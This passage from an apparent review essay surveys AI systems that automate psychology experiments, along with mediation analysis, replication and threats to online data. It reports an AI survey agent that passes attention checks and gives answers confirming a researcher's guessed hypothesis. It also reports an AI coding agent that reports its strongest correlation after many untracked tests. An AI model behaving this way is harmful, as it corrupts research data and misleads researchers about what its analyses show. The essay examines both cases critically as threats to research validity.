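For example, two theories might start out equally likely, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. For one pair of sequences, the first theory gives a 0.9 probability that a participant will choose the left one, and the second theory gives 0.1. If the participant chooses left, Bayes's rule raises the first theory's probability from 0.5 to 0.9, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. If the participant chooses right, the second theory's probability rises to 0.9, and the entropy again falls to 0.47 bits. The expected gain is therefore 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. For another pair, the theories give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Either choice then leaves an entropy of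 0.97 bits, so the expected gain is only 0.03 bits, roughly one-eighteenth of the gain from the first pair.

If both theories predict 0.9, the expected gain is zero, even if people would actually choose left only half the time, which would show that both theories are wrong. The score depends on disagreement among the listed theories, so it does not favor pairs on which they all make the same mistake. AUTO-PSYCH's critic can detect such a mistake only if the data happen to include one of those pairs.

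AUTO-PSYCH also treats all the listed theories as equally likely at the start of each round, regardless of earlier answers. Some of the participants' effort therefore goes into distinguishing between theories that already fit those answers badly.

The benefit of choosing experiments well is clearest in simulations. *ATLAS* (Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system designed to infer how a simulated learner learns. The learner chooses repeatedly between options, and an experiment is a schedule of which options give a reward on each trial. ATLAS trains a set of small neural networks on the choices so far, and each network is a different candidate for the learner's rule. It then looks for a schedule on which the networks' predictions differ. It starts from a random schedule, switches one reward on or off at a time, and keeps the changes that increase the difference.

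After 100 experiments of this kind, ATLAS had found the correct structure in all eight runs for each of two learners. Random schedules needed 1,000 experiments to do as well. A type of schedule that researchers commonly use needed 1,000 for one learner and never matched ATLAS for the other. Across all their measures, Éltető and colleagues report that ATLAS needed five to ten times fewer experiments than random schedules.

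ATLAS has not been tested with human participants, and the networks could represent both of the rules they were meant to recover. Éltető and colleagues warn that when every candidate explanation is badly wrong, choosing experiments on which the candidates disagree can keep producing irrelevant data. They cite earlier work in which random experiments sometimes did better for this reason. A missing explanation can therefore lead to the wrong experiments as well as make a ranking unreliable. It is a separate question whether informative experiments keep a system from confirming its own ideas.

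### What AUTO-PSYCH found

Prystawski and colleagues first tested whether the system could recover a theory they already knew. They removed one of the four seed theories from the list and used it to simulate participants, repeating this five times for each theory. The system's best program consistently came closer to the removed theory than the best remaining seed did.

An LLM might recover participants' rules by recalling the psychological literature, so the team also simulated participants who followed rules that no psychologist would propose. One of them judged a sequence of coin flips more random the more heads it had. The system recovered these rules even more accurately, perhaps because they were simpler. It recovered rules much less reliably without the critic and the refinement that follows it.

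The team then ran the whole process on people three times. Each replicate began with the same four theories and had three rounds of 40 participants, which gave about 11,000 answers in all. Every replicate ended with a theory that fitted that replicate's data better than the starting theories did, though only slightly better in the third.

A theory has an advantage on the data the system used to develop it, so the researchers refitted each winning theory, and the seed theories, to the data from the other two replicates. The table shows the share of variation in average choices (R²) that each theory explained in those data.

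| Replicate | Winning theory | Winner's R² | Best seed's R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance from a prototype | 0.604 | 0.499 |
| 2 | Accumulation of evidence | 0.664 | 0.579 |
| 3 | Fair coin or regular process, with a penalty for balance | 0.636 | 0.615 |

The first two winners beat the best seed by about five standard errors on the score the system uses for ranking. The third beat it by 21.6 points with a standard error of 18.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers re-estimated the parameters on the new data, so they tested the form of each theory rather than its exact parameter values.

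The gain over published ideas was moderate. Over all the data, the first replicate's winner had an R² of 0.664, compared with 0.563 for the best seed, a theory that was on the list from the start. Because people's answers are noisy, the team estimated that no theory could exceed about 0.80. The winner therefore explained 83 percent of the explainable variance, and the best seed explained 70 percent. Prystawski and colleagues call the new theories largely conservative revisions of the seeds.

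### Similar predictions, different accounts of the mind

The winning theories describe different mental processes. In the first replicate's theory, people compare a sequence with a prototype, and a free parameter sets how severely they penalize large deviations. The second replicate produced two nearly identical theories in which each flip, or each run of flips, adds some evidence that the sequence is random, but that evidence counts for less when the sequence deviates from a prototype. In the third replicate's theory, people weigh whether a fair coin or a more regular process produced the sequence, and they also distrust sequences whose heads and tails are too evenly balanced.

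The four winners still made similar predictions. The typical difference between any two of them in the predicted probability of a choice was at most about 9 percentage points.

The sequences HTHTHTHT and HTTHHHTH show how this can happen. The first switches between heads and tails at all seven opportunities, and the second at four. Someone with a prototype that switches a little more than half the time will find the first sequence too regular. Someone who weighs possible causes will notice that strict alternation starting with heads would always produce the first sequence, while a fair coin would produce it only once in 256 attempts on average. Both people choose the second sequence, and their choice doesn't reveal which comparison they made. The theories depend on much the same features of a sequence, and each has parameters that can be adjusted to match its predictions to people's answers.

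More answers of the same kind would separate the theories only slowly. If two of them predict 0.55 and 0.45, the expected information gain is about 0.007 bits, roughly a seventieth of the gain in the first example above. The four winning theories may disagree much more on other pairs of sequences, and the design component could look for those pairs if it were given all four theories. But each replicate compared only its own theories, and Prystawski and colleagues leave comparing the four winners to future experiments.

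In their review of the field, *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) count this among the main obstacles to automated theory building. They suggest requiring a theory to predict recordings of brain activity as well as choices, since two programs that produce the same choices may imply different quantities inside the head. They also doubt that information gain is a sufficient goal, because it can favour odd cases that separate theories without teaching anybody much. They would add an LLM judge of how interesting a result is, but they expect it might reward mere novelty.

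### AutoCog and its follow-up study

AutoCog, another system from 2026, studies how people choose between two products rated by more and less reliable experts, a task like the one Binz and colleagues used with Centaur. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system compares two theories at a time. For each theory, an LLM-based component proposes an experiment in which that theory should do better, along with a statistic to measure the difference. A program simulates the experiment under both theories to check that 25 participants should be enough to tell them apart. The system then recruits 25 people on Prolific for each of the two experiments, or 250 people over five cycles, and revises or replaces the theory that does worse.

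In simulations, AutoCog found the rule "repeat the previous choice" in all three runs when it designed its own experiments, and in none when the designs were random. It found a rule that relies on the least reliable expert in two of three runs with its own designs, and again in none with random ones. Three runs per condition is very few, but the results agree with those from ATLAS.

The first run with human participants used only yes-or-no ratings. It produced a theory that other researchers, including Binz and colleagues, had found independently. According to this theory, people weight the experts by their reliability, but some exaggerate the differences between experts and others understate them.

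The second run used ratings on a numerical scale and ended with two equally accurate theories. In one, ratings have diminishing returns, so a step from 0 to 1 counts more than a step from 4 to 5. In the other, people consider only whether a rating reaches some threshold. The researchers themselves chose diminishing returns after noticing that the threshold theory predicted a nearly even split for 54 percent of the product pairs, compared with 20 percent for diminishing returns.

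They also designed and preregistered a follow-up study with 150 new participants, which had three parts:

- Fifty people chose between products for which diminishing returns and a simpler rule made opposite predictions. Their choices matched diminishing returns 26 to 36 percentage points more often, depending on which of three simpler rules it was up against.
- A hundred others chose between an advantage low on the scale and an equally large one higher up. They preferred the low one 58 percent of the time, with a 95 percent interval from 54 to 62 percent.
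- The same hundred people saw the same differences between products at the bottom of the scale and again further up. The differences mattered slightly more at the bottom, by 2.9 percentage points. This passed the planned one-sided test, but the interval runs from −0.3 to 6.1.

The first two results are good evidence against the three simpler rules. However, the follow-up did not directly test the threshold theory, which had tied with the winner. Diminishing returns are also a familiar idea in the study of choice, and Jagadish and colleagues point out the resemblance to prospect theory, an account of how people value gains and losses.

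### Three studies from one group of participants

The Australian company Explore Science automated a different part of the work with a system that writes hypotheses, a preregistration document, the analysis and a complete manuscript. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) reports three studies that the system produced. The team had given it a task that measures how precisely people remember what they have just seen, another that measures how well they rotate objects in their minds, and a questionnaire about how vivid their mental images are.

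The system recruited 288 people for the first study, and 277 gave usable data. All three studies analysed this one data set, and their main results were null:

- People with more precise visual memory were not reliably better at mental rotation.
- People with vivid imagery showed no greater influence of one trial on the next.
- Precision of visual memory had a negligible relationship with wider spatial ability.

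Null results like these are hard to interpret. The system's own calculation for the third study called for 566 participants, about twice as many as it had. The first manuscript also raises a problem of measurement. A task can show the same effect in nearly everyone and for that very reason be poor at telling people apart. Unreliable measures shrink a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

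If the true correlation is 0.3 and both measures have a reliability of 0.4, the expected correlation in the data is 0.12. A study of 277 people has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation that small. The first study checked the reliability of its measures. The second discussed reliability at length but did not test it, so reviewers thought its conclusions were too confident.

The system spent about 17 hours on each study on average, half of them on analysis. Computing cost about 114 dollars per study, and paying the participants cost about 4,500 dollars. At these prices, spending less on participants will save more money than making the system write faster.

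Besides paying for the study, people chose the tasks and obtained ethics approval beforehand. The tasks came as a finished online experiment that had already been validated. People also checked the recruitment settings, launched the study by hand and monitored messages from participants. At the end they picked the best versions of the figures.

The scientists who reviewed the manuscripts praised the writing, the data screening and the choice of statistical methods. They also found errors that a reader might miss in such fluent text. The second study treated two perfectly correlated quantities as independent and gave inconsistent participant numbers. The third applied a theory of visual memory to tasks it does not cover, called a link new without mentioning closely related research, and gave a confusing account of a threshold that was preregistered at 70 percent but applied at 65. Wehr and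 colleagues add that the system's later checks tend to miss early mistakes, because once a false premise is in place, the system's components build on it.

To see how much depended on chance, they reran the third study five times, starting each time from the same idea. The analyses differed considerably, but all five runs led to the same broad conclusion, which suggests that it did not depend on one choice of method. The reruns can't show that new participants would give the same result, since every run used the same 277 people.

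### What was automatic and what people had fixed

Each of the three teams describes its system as a first of some kind. They can all do so because they automated different things.

| | AUTO-PSYCH | AutoCog | Explore Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed by people | Question, type of trial, four theories | Question, type of trial, two theories | Two tasks and a questionnaire |
| Chosen by the system | New theories, pairs of sequences | New theories, ratings and reliabilities, statistics | Hypotheses, sample size, analysis, text |
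| Launch of the experiment | Automatic | Automatic | By hand |
| Rounds of new human data | Three per replicate | Five per run | One |
| Result | A program that predicts choices | A program that predicts choices | A manuscript |

AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog use human data to change both the theory and the next experiment, so their research loops are more complete than that of the Explore Science system. This was possible because people had narrowed the problem until a program could score any theory and build any experiment. Explore Science had a wider choice of research questions, but it could not alter its tasks and never collected new data in response to its results.

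The type of trial a system can run limits what it can discover. AUTO-PSYCH's template only lets participants choose between two given sequences, so the system could not have asked them to write down their own random sequence, which might have helped distinguish between its winning theories. Jagadish and colleagues make the general point in their review, where they leave it to researchers to decide what is worth asking, design the language a system uses to describe experiments, and collect rich human data.

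Automatic recruitment could also admit AI agents in place of people. Agents can now complete many tasks on the web unaided. *CogArena* (2026) introduces a benchmark for how well they complete online behavioural experiments, and describes them as a threat to the validity of data collected online. AUTO-PSYCH accepted fluent English speakers in the United States with an approval rate of at least 98 percent on earlier studies. An agent using a participant's account could pass that filter, and the system might then revise its theory of human judgement to fit another LLM's answers.

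### Single minds and groups

AUTO-PSYCH, the Explore Science system and AutoCog study individual cognition, not social patterns. Their participants sit alone at a screen, and nobody's answer affects anyone else's. Of the systems described so far, S-Researcher comes closest to automated research on a social mechanism, but it had only one experiment with people.

Part of the reason is that each participant provides more data in a judgment task than in a group game. Forty people who each judge 32 pairs of sequences give AUTO-PSYCH 1,280 answers in less than an hour, whereas the same number playing a four-player public goods game form ten groups, which count as only ten independent observations. Group members also have to be online at the same time, and one who leaves can spoil the other three members' data.

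Social situations are also harder to write down. A computer can list every pair of coin sequences up to eight flips long, but nobody has a similar list of the ways a leader might influence a group. Jagadish and colleagues note that the usual formal language for decision tasks (states, actions and rewards) does not naturally describe several people responding to one another. Cedeno-Mieles and colleagues used a word game with only four actions, including pausing to think, but they still had to build three successive models before one could predict how players would behave with different numbers of neighbours.

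## What a human experiment can show about a mechanism

Random assignment can show that a treatment has an effect without showing how the treatment produces it, as in the experiments on leaders. This is also true when an AI system proposed the hypothesis.

### A redesigned sign-up form

Sengupta and colleagues tested one of EXPERIGEN's hypotheses on the website of a large consumer company. The system had started from the idea that sign-up forms in page footers do badly. After exploring the data and controlling for the form's position and the type of page, it arrived at the more specific hypothesis that horizontally centred forms with a soft shadow get sign-ups at 3.8 times the usual rate. The company then split its visitors at random between its usual design and one that followed the hypothesis. The usual design brought in about 3,400 sign-ups and the new one about 15,100, or 4.4 times as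 many.

This is strong evidence of an effect. Neither luck nor a difference between the two sets of visitors could plausibly explain such a gap, and its size is close to what the system had estimated from existing pages. But the experiment compared two designs that differed in more than one way. The new form was centred and had a shadow, and if the old one was in the footer, its position on the page also changed. Centring might account for the entire gain, or the two features might work only in combination. To separate the effects of centring and the shadow, the company would need to test four versions: the usual form, one that is only centred, one with only a shadow, and one with both.

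Even if that experiment showed that centring the form caused the whole increase in sign-ups, it would not show why. Visitors may notice a centred form sooner, or they may trust a page that looks professionally made. The company can keep the new form without knowing which explanation is right, but it would need to know before redesigning a page that people open only to sign up. Nobody overlooks the form on such a page, so centring should add few sign-ups there if it works by making the form easier to notice.

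### Measuring the step in between

To investigate, the company could record whether each visitor scrolled to the form and estimate how much of the gain came through that intermediate step. Researchers call such a step a mediator, meaning a variable through which a cause is supposed to act on an outcome.

*Three Mediation Stories Three Analytic Strategies* (2018) explains the standard method with families who move to an affluent neighbourhood. Moving may reduce depression because it reduces exposure to violence. The researcher fits two equations to the data:

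violence = constant + a × moved + error

depression = constant + b × violence + c × moved + error

The product a × b is the indirect effect, which runs through violence. The coefficient c is the direct effect, which covers every other route. Their sum is the total effect of moving.

The method fails if violence affects movers and stayers differently, because then no single b describes both groups. It also fails if people who experience violence differ from other people in ways that affect depression. A lottery that decides which families move does not solve the second problem, because it does not decide who then experiences violence.

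The statistician Kosuke Imai and his colleagues have worked out what the method has to assume. The treatment must be as good as random, which an experimenter can guarantee. The mediator must also be as good as random among people who received the same treatment and have the same measured background. *Causal Mediation Analysis with an Application to a Job Search*, which uses this approach, calls the assumptions needed to identify a mechanism strong and untestable. The difficulty is that an indirect effect compares an outcome that can be observed with one that cannot. For a follower in a public goods game, the first is the gift the follower makes with a leader, and the second is the gift the same follower would make with a leader but with the expectations he or she would have had without one.

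### How the method can find a mechanism that does not exist

Suppose researchers give some groups a leader (T = 1) and others none (T = 0). They measure what each follower expects the others to give (M) and what the follower gives (Y). Followers also differ in a trait that nobody measures, such as general trust in people (U). The true relationships are:

M = 0.5T + U

Y = 0.6U

Having a leader raises expectations by 0.5. Trusting people expect more from others and give more. But neither leaders nor expectations affect gifts, so changing a follower's expectation would not change the gift.

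The first regression correctly finds that a = 0.5. To see what the second one finds, rearrange the first relationship into U = M − 0.5T and substitute it into the second:

Y = 0.6 × (M − 0.5T) = 0.6M − 0.3T

The regression therefore gives b = 0.6 and a direct effect of c = −0.30. The estimated indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. Neither effect exists, but an analyst might conclude that leaders raise gifts by raising expectations, and that they also discourage followers in some other way that cancels out the increase.

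Comparing two followers shows the source of the error. The first has no leader and a trust score of 10, so she expects 10 and gives 6. The second has a leader and a trust score of 9.5, so he also expects 10 but gives 5.7. The regression compares followers with equal expectations, and among them, those with a leader are always less trusting because the leader supplied part of their expectation. Random assignment made followers in the two conditions equally trusting on average, but comparing only those with the same expectation removes that balance.

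In this example, a total effect of zero might make the analyst suspicious, but there is no such warning when the leader does have an effect. Suppose leaders raise gifts by 0.3 for a reason that has nothing to do with expectations, so that Y = 0.6U + 0.3T. The same substitution gives Y = 0.6M, with no direct effect, so expectations wrongly appear to explain the whole leader effect.

Gächter and Renner found that players with the same expectation gave the same amount with or without a leader. A hidden trait alone is unlikely to explain this result, because the two numbers would have to cancel almost exactly. But a weaker trait could still have inflated the part of the leader's effect that seems to operate through beliefs.

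A sensitivity analysis can show how fragile such a result is. The analyst supposes that hidden traits create a certain correlation between the unexplained parts of M and Y, then recalculates the indirect effect. The stronger the correlation needed to reduce the effect to zero, the less fragile the result. Readers still have to judge whether hidden traits are likely to create a correlation that strong.

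### Taking control of the mediator

Experimenters can also change the mediator directly. For example, they could truthfully tell some followers about an earlier group that gave a lot. If this raises the followers' expectations and their gifts, expectations probably affect gifts. This inference assumes that the message changes nothing else, but it may also change how much followers think they ought to give, in which case they might be following a norm.

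Bullock, Green and Ha (2010), in *Yes, but what's the mechanism?*, regard such experiments as a step in the right direction but warn that some threats to inference remain. One is that effects can differ between people. Suppose that a leader raises the expectations of half the followers by 1 token, but these followers give the same amount whatever they expect. A leader doesn't change the expectations of the other half, but they give 1 token more for each additional token they expect. On average, a leader raises expectations by 0.5 tokens, and an experiment that raises everyone's expectations by 1 token raises gifts by 0.5 tokens. Multiplying the two averages gives an indirect effect of 0.25 tokens, but the true indirect effect is zero for every follower.

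Another approach is to stop the mediator from changing. Experimenters could replace the other followers with computer players and announce in advance what these will give, so that the leader's gift cannot alter anyone's expectation of them. Chetty and Imai (2025), in *Uncovering Causal Mechanisms*, discuss the quantity that such an experiment measures, the controlled direct effect:

controlled direct effect at m = average of Y(1, m) − Y(0, m)

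Here Y(1, m) is what a follower would give with a leader, and Y(0, m) what the follower would give without one, if the expectation were fixed at m. Jack and Recalde did something similar in Bolivia when they told some residents how good the schoolbooks were, so the leader's gift gave those residents little new information about the books' quality.

If the leader effect disappears once followers' expectations are fixed, the leader probably influenced followers through those expectations. This assumes that fixing expectations leaves the leader's other influences intact, but using computer players to fix them might also weaken followers' concern for fairness. The level at which the experimenters fix the expectation may also matter. If followers respond to leaders only when they expect little from the other players, fixing a high expectation will remove the leader effect even if it never worked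 through expectations.

In 2013 Imai, Dustin Tingley and Teppei Yamamoto proposed dividing participants at random between two experiments. In the first, researchers assign only the treatment, and in the second they assign both the treatment and the mediator. The indirect effect equals the total effect in the first experiment minus the controlled direct effect in the second, provided that each person's direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. Without that condition, the two experiments give only a range of possible values for the indirect effect.

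Experimenters can also test rival mechanisms without manipulating the mediator, by finding a situation in which the mechanisms predict different outcomes. S-Researcher's experiment did this by making some leaders' gifts compulsory, and the results counted against repayment of kindness as the main explanation. Such a test needs extra assumptions to connect each mechanism to its prediction. This one assumed, for instance, that followers believed the leader had no choice.

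Agreement between these designs is more convincing than any one result because the designs depend on different assumptions. Rohrer and colleagues (2022) examined the mediation models that psychologists commonly use and concluded that a single study can rarely give a satisfying answer about a process.

### Fifteen teams and five hypotheses

Every experiment also needs an operationalization, the concrete manipulation or measure that stands for an abstract concept. In a public goods game, researchers could operationalize "intent" as a compulsory gift, a message from the leader, or a choice between a kind and an unkind option, and each version might give a different result.

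Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, measured how much such choices matter. They gave 15 research teams five questions from social psychology, such as whether negotiators who open with an extreme offer earn less trust. The organizers phrased each question neutrally, so most teams did not know which answer the original researchers had predicted. The teams worked separately and produced 64 sets of study materials, including the five original ones. The organizers randomly assigned about 7,500 people to one version of each study, then repeated the process with another 7,500 from a different source.

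For four of the five hypotheses, different versions produced significant effects in opposite directions. Even for the hypothesis with the narrowest range, the effects ran from −0.37 to 0.26 standard deviations. In the first sample, chance accounted for between 1 and 24 percent of the variation across versions, depending on the hypothesis. Since participants had been assigned to versions at random, the rest must have come from the materials.

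Weak materials do not seem to be the main reason. Landy and colleagues repeated the analysis without 18 versions that other scientists had rated as relatively uninformative, and got similar results. Also, no team was consistently better at producing large effects.

Pooling all the versions supported two of the hypotheses. Extreme opening offers reduced trust by 0.82 standard deviations, and continuing to work without needing the money increased moral credit by 0.29. In the first sample, the moral credit effect averaged 0.33, and its confidence interval implies that the effects of the 13 versions had a standard deviation of about 0.3. If such effects follow a normal curve, roughly one version in eight would show an effect in the opposite direction even though the hypothesis holds on average. A researcher who ran only such a version would reject the hypothesis, however many people took part.

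Using only short online questionnaires probably made the versions more alike. Video, a live negotiation or a laboratory game would allow more variety.

Automated systems could help with this problem because an LLM can write twenty versions of a study almost as easily as one. Dividing the same number of participants among the versions would show whether the result depends on the wording, although the estimate for each version would be less precise.

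### Whether results hold up when others repeat them

Repeating a study with the same materials tests whether the original result was a fluke. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, did this for 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. All the claims were positive results, from fields including psychology, economics, education and political science. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original researchers had not analysed. The repeat studies were large enough to have a median power of 99.6 percent to detect an effect of the original size.

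The most common criterion for a successful replication is a significant result in the same direction as the original. By that standard, 55.1 percent of the claims replicated, or 49.3 percent when each paper counted once. The median effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats. Some shrinkage was to be expected, because the team had selected only positive results, and a study that overestimates its effect is more likely to get a positive result.

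The success rate ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent across 13 criteria. The highest figure comes from pooling the original and repeat data, so the original result counts toward its own confirmation. The criteria that compare the sizes of the two effects give some of the lowest figures because they count a real but much smaller effect as a failure.

van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, found that none of the methods they examined could reliably decide whether a finding had replicated from one original study and one repeat of typical size. They therefore combined each pair to estimate a single effect. Depending on the method, this effect differed significantly from zero in 59.2 to 81.3 percent of pairs. The combined estimates were much closer to the repeat's effect than to the original's. "About half" is therefore a fair summary of the usual criterion,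 but it does not mean that the other half of the claims are false.

A system that bases its sample size on inflated effects in the literature can also recruit too few participants. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation, a study needs about 123 participants if the correlation is 0.25 and about 780 if it is 0.10. A study with 123 participants would usually miss a correlation of 0.10, and the system might then discard a correct hypothesis.

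However, replicating a result provides little evidence about its mechanism. Tyner and colleagues point out that an original study and its repeat can share a confound or a faulty measure. In the example with trust and expectations, every new sample would show the same incorrect indirect effect of 0.30. The company's redesigned form would probably succeed again too, but that would not show which feature mattered.

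### One game, one population, one set of parameters

A repeatable result can still hold only under narrow conditions. Public goods games, for example, differ in the number of players and rounds, the return per token, and whether players can talk. Most experiments vary one or two of these settings and fix the others. Even with only two options each, 14 settings would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possible games.

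Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues have proposed "integrative experiments," which sample many conditions from such a space and use the results to predict new ones. In *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), Alsobay, Rand, Almaatouq and colleagues applied the idea to punishment, where players can pay to reduce another player's earnings. Earlier studies disagreed about whether punishment leaves groups better or worse off.

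The team varied 14 settings, including group size (2 to 20 players), game length (1 to 30 rounds), and how much each contributed token returned to every player (0.06 to 0.7 tokens). The experiment had 7,100 participants and 360 conditions, arranged in pairs that differed only in whether punishment was allowed. The first wave had 160 pairs, and the team ran each condition once to cover as many combinations of settings as possible. The second wave had 20 new pairs, with 8 to 12 groups in each condition.

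In the first wave, punishment raised average contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what players had. But both the punisher and the punished player lose money, and overall efficiency fell from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 (the group contributes nothing) to 1 (it contributes everything). The effect differed widely between settings. In the second wave, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in one setting and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in another. The most extreme of 20 results will always be partly due to luck, but statistical tests indicated that the effects varied more than chance would explain.

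The team fitted a statistical model to the first wave and used it to predict efficiency with punishment in the second. The model accounted for 53 percent of the variation. The average forecast of 53 academics accounted for 2 percent, and that of 500 laypeople for 5 percent. None of the 553 forecasters did better than the model. The size of the model's advantage is uncertain because there were only 20 new settings to predict, and the interval for its lead over the academics just includes zero.

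Whether players could chat was by far the most useful predictor. Scrambling that setting increased the model's error by 60 percent. The damage a punishment does relative to its cost, which many researchers have studied, hardly mattered. Some settings had opposite effects in different games. Starting contributions in the shared fund, so that players had to withdraw them, made punishment work better when players could withdraw any amount, but worse when they had to choose between all and nothing.

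Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could chat, and less so when they could see one another's earnings. Alsobay and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot identify why visible earnings matter. Players may become discouraged when they see free riders getting rich, or they may avoid punishing others for fear of retaliation. The integrative experiment shows the conditions under which an effect occurs, and each unexpected change in the effect across those conditions is a new fact that a candidate mechanism has to explain.

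The same approach could test explanations of the leader effect. If leaders work by changing expectations, they should matter less in groups that can chat, because chatting gives players another way to learn what the others plan to do. S-Researcher's experiment used only one version of the game, so it could not test this prediction.

Alsobay and colleagues varied the game but recruited all their participants from two online platforms. Earlier research found that the effect of punishment differs between societies, so the model is probably less accurate for people elsewhere.

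### Participants who are, or use, language models

All these designs assume that people produce the answers. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that completes surveys without human help. It passed 99.8 percent of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch respondents who are not reading. According to the commentary *Who Answered This Survey?*, these checks still caught careless people and simple bots a year earlier. Westwood also reported that the agent could guess a researcher's hypothesis and give answers that supported it.

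An agent's ability to do this does not show that many agents are doing it. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, a preregistered study from 2026, looked for agents among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. The detector flagged 11 to 16 percent of respondents on Amazon Mechanical Turk and 1 percent or fewer on every other platform. The flagged respondents gave poor answers, more like those of old scripted bots than of LLMs.

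The recruitment company Prolific funded this study and built the detector, and the lead author, Andrew Gordon, works there. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood declined an invitation to collaborate and objects that outside researchers cannot check the detector. In a trial, the detector flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by people. With samples of that size, the true rate of misses or false alarms could be as high as about 2.4 percent. The trial used four commercial chatbots and Prolific's own agent, so it does not show how well the detector would catch an agent built to evade it. Gordon told Retraction Watch that the situation could change quickly.

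People who ask an LLM for help are a different problem, as Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue in a reply to Westwood. (Gordon is a co-author, and Rothschild has advised Prolific.) *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports repeatedly finding answers that evidently came from LLMs, in up to 45 percent of submissions. One telltale phrase was "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do". The paper also cites a study in which up to 24 percent of workers used an LLM even though the researchers had asked them not to. Gordon's team also found signs of LLM help, mainly on open-ended or difficult questions.

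Dishonest or careless people may still do more damage than agents or LLM help. In Gordon's study, the quality of human answers varied between types of platform by several times as much as agents and LLM help could explain. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the psychologist Leib Litman describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money, some of whom know little English. Their answers often look like those of bots.

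For a system that tests its own hypotheses, however, careless people and LLMs cause different errors. Random answers mostly hide real effects, whereas LLM answers can create false ones. If a share s of the answers comes from LLMs, the expected result is:

observed effect = (1 − s) × effect on people + s × effect on LLMs

Suppose a treatment has no effect on people but raises an LLM's gift by 2 tokens. If LLMs supply 15 percent of the answers, the study will show an average effect of 0.3 tokens, which will be statistically significant in a large enough sample. The worry is realistic because in Cui and colleagues' tests, simulated participants showed significant effects in most of the cases where people had shown none. If an LLM proposed the hypothesis, other LLMs trained on similar text may well behave as the hypothesis predicts. The "human" experiment would then partly repeat the simulation,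 and their agreement would look like confirmation.

The risk depends on the task. AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog recruit through Prolific, where the measured share of agents is low, and their short choice tasks give people little reason to ask an LLM for help. But participants respond by clicking, which leaves no text for a researcher to inspect. Group games are more vulnerable, because one agent can influence everyone else in its group. If 1 percent of participants are agents, about 4 percent of four-player groups will contain at least one. At 16 percent, about half will. Repeating an important result in a supervised laboratory would remove most of this doubt, but the studies would be smaller and slower.

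## When the data that suggested a hypothesis also support it

A system that searches a data set for its strongest pattern will always find one, and the same data will then seem to support it. This can mislead researchers even if every participant is a real person who answers honestly. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave behavioural data on 100 people to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs, and asked whether the data contained any interesting patterns. The agent compared every pair of variables and reported the strongest correlation first, which was that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (r = −0.23, p = 0.019).

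In a single planned test, chance alone would produce a correlation this strong (p = 0.019) about once in 53 tries. But Claude Code tested many correlations. Just nine variables form 36 pairs, and if no two were related and the 36 tests were independent, the strongest correlation would still reach p = 0.019 about half the time.

### The best of many false hypotheses

Suppose a system tests 20 independent hypotheses, all of them false. Each has a 0.95 chance of missing significance at the 0.05 level, so the chance that at least one reaches it is:

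1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

The size of the winning estimate is misleading too. A standard error measures how far estimates typically fall from the truth. If 20 treatments have no effect, their estimates divided by their standard errors behave like 20 random draws from a normal curve centred on zero. The chance that all 20 draws fall below x is Φ(x)^20, where Φ(x) is the chance that one does, and the largest draw averages 1.87. In an experiment with 50 people in each of two groups, one standard error is 0.2 standard deviations, so the best of 20 useless treatments would appear, on average, to have an effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

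| False hypotheses tested | Chance that at least one has p < 0.05 | Average of the largest estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 1.16 |
| 20 | 64% | 1.87 |
| 100 | 99% | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 3.24 |

This bias is a selection effect: it arises when researchers report a result because it was the best of many. The bias is usually weaker in real data sets than in the table, because hypotheses about the same data overlap. For example, testing twenty rewordings of one idea carries little more risk than testing it once. The bias also affects true hypotheses, since the one with the best result probably benefited from chance.

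Researchers used the same data to suggest and support a hypothesis long before LLMs. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell University, known for reporting, for example, that larger plates make people overeat. Investigators found that the laboratory had often sliced and reanalysed its data until something became significant, a practice known as p-hacking. The laboratory had 18 papers retracted, and Wansink resigned. An AI agent can run as many analyses in minutes, and its user may never learn how many it ran.

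### How an inflated estimate weakens the follow-up

Researchers who want to test a selected hypothesis on new people have to decide how many to recruit. For 80 percent power, with the effect d measured in standard deviations, they need roughly:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 comes from the significance threshold and the 0.84 from the power. If the search produced an estimate of 0.4, the formula gives 98 people per group. But if the true effect is only 0.2, the expected difference is 1.4 standard errors, below the 1.96 required for significance, and the follow-up has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting the effect.

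A significant result in the right direction would also overstate the true effect of 0.2 by at least 40 percent, because with 98 people per group an estimate must reach 0.28 to be significant. Planning for an effect of 0.2 from the start avoids most of this overstatement, but it requires about 392 people per group, four times as many.

### What a significant result is worth

The probability that a significant finding is true depends partly on the prior, here the share of true hypotheses among those that the researchers test:

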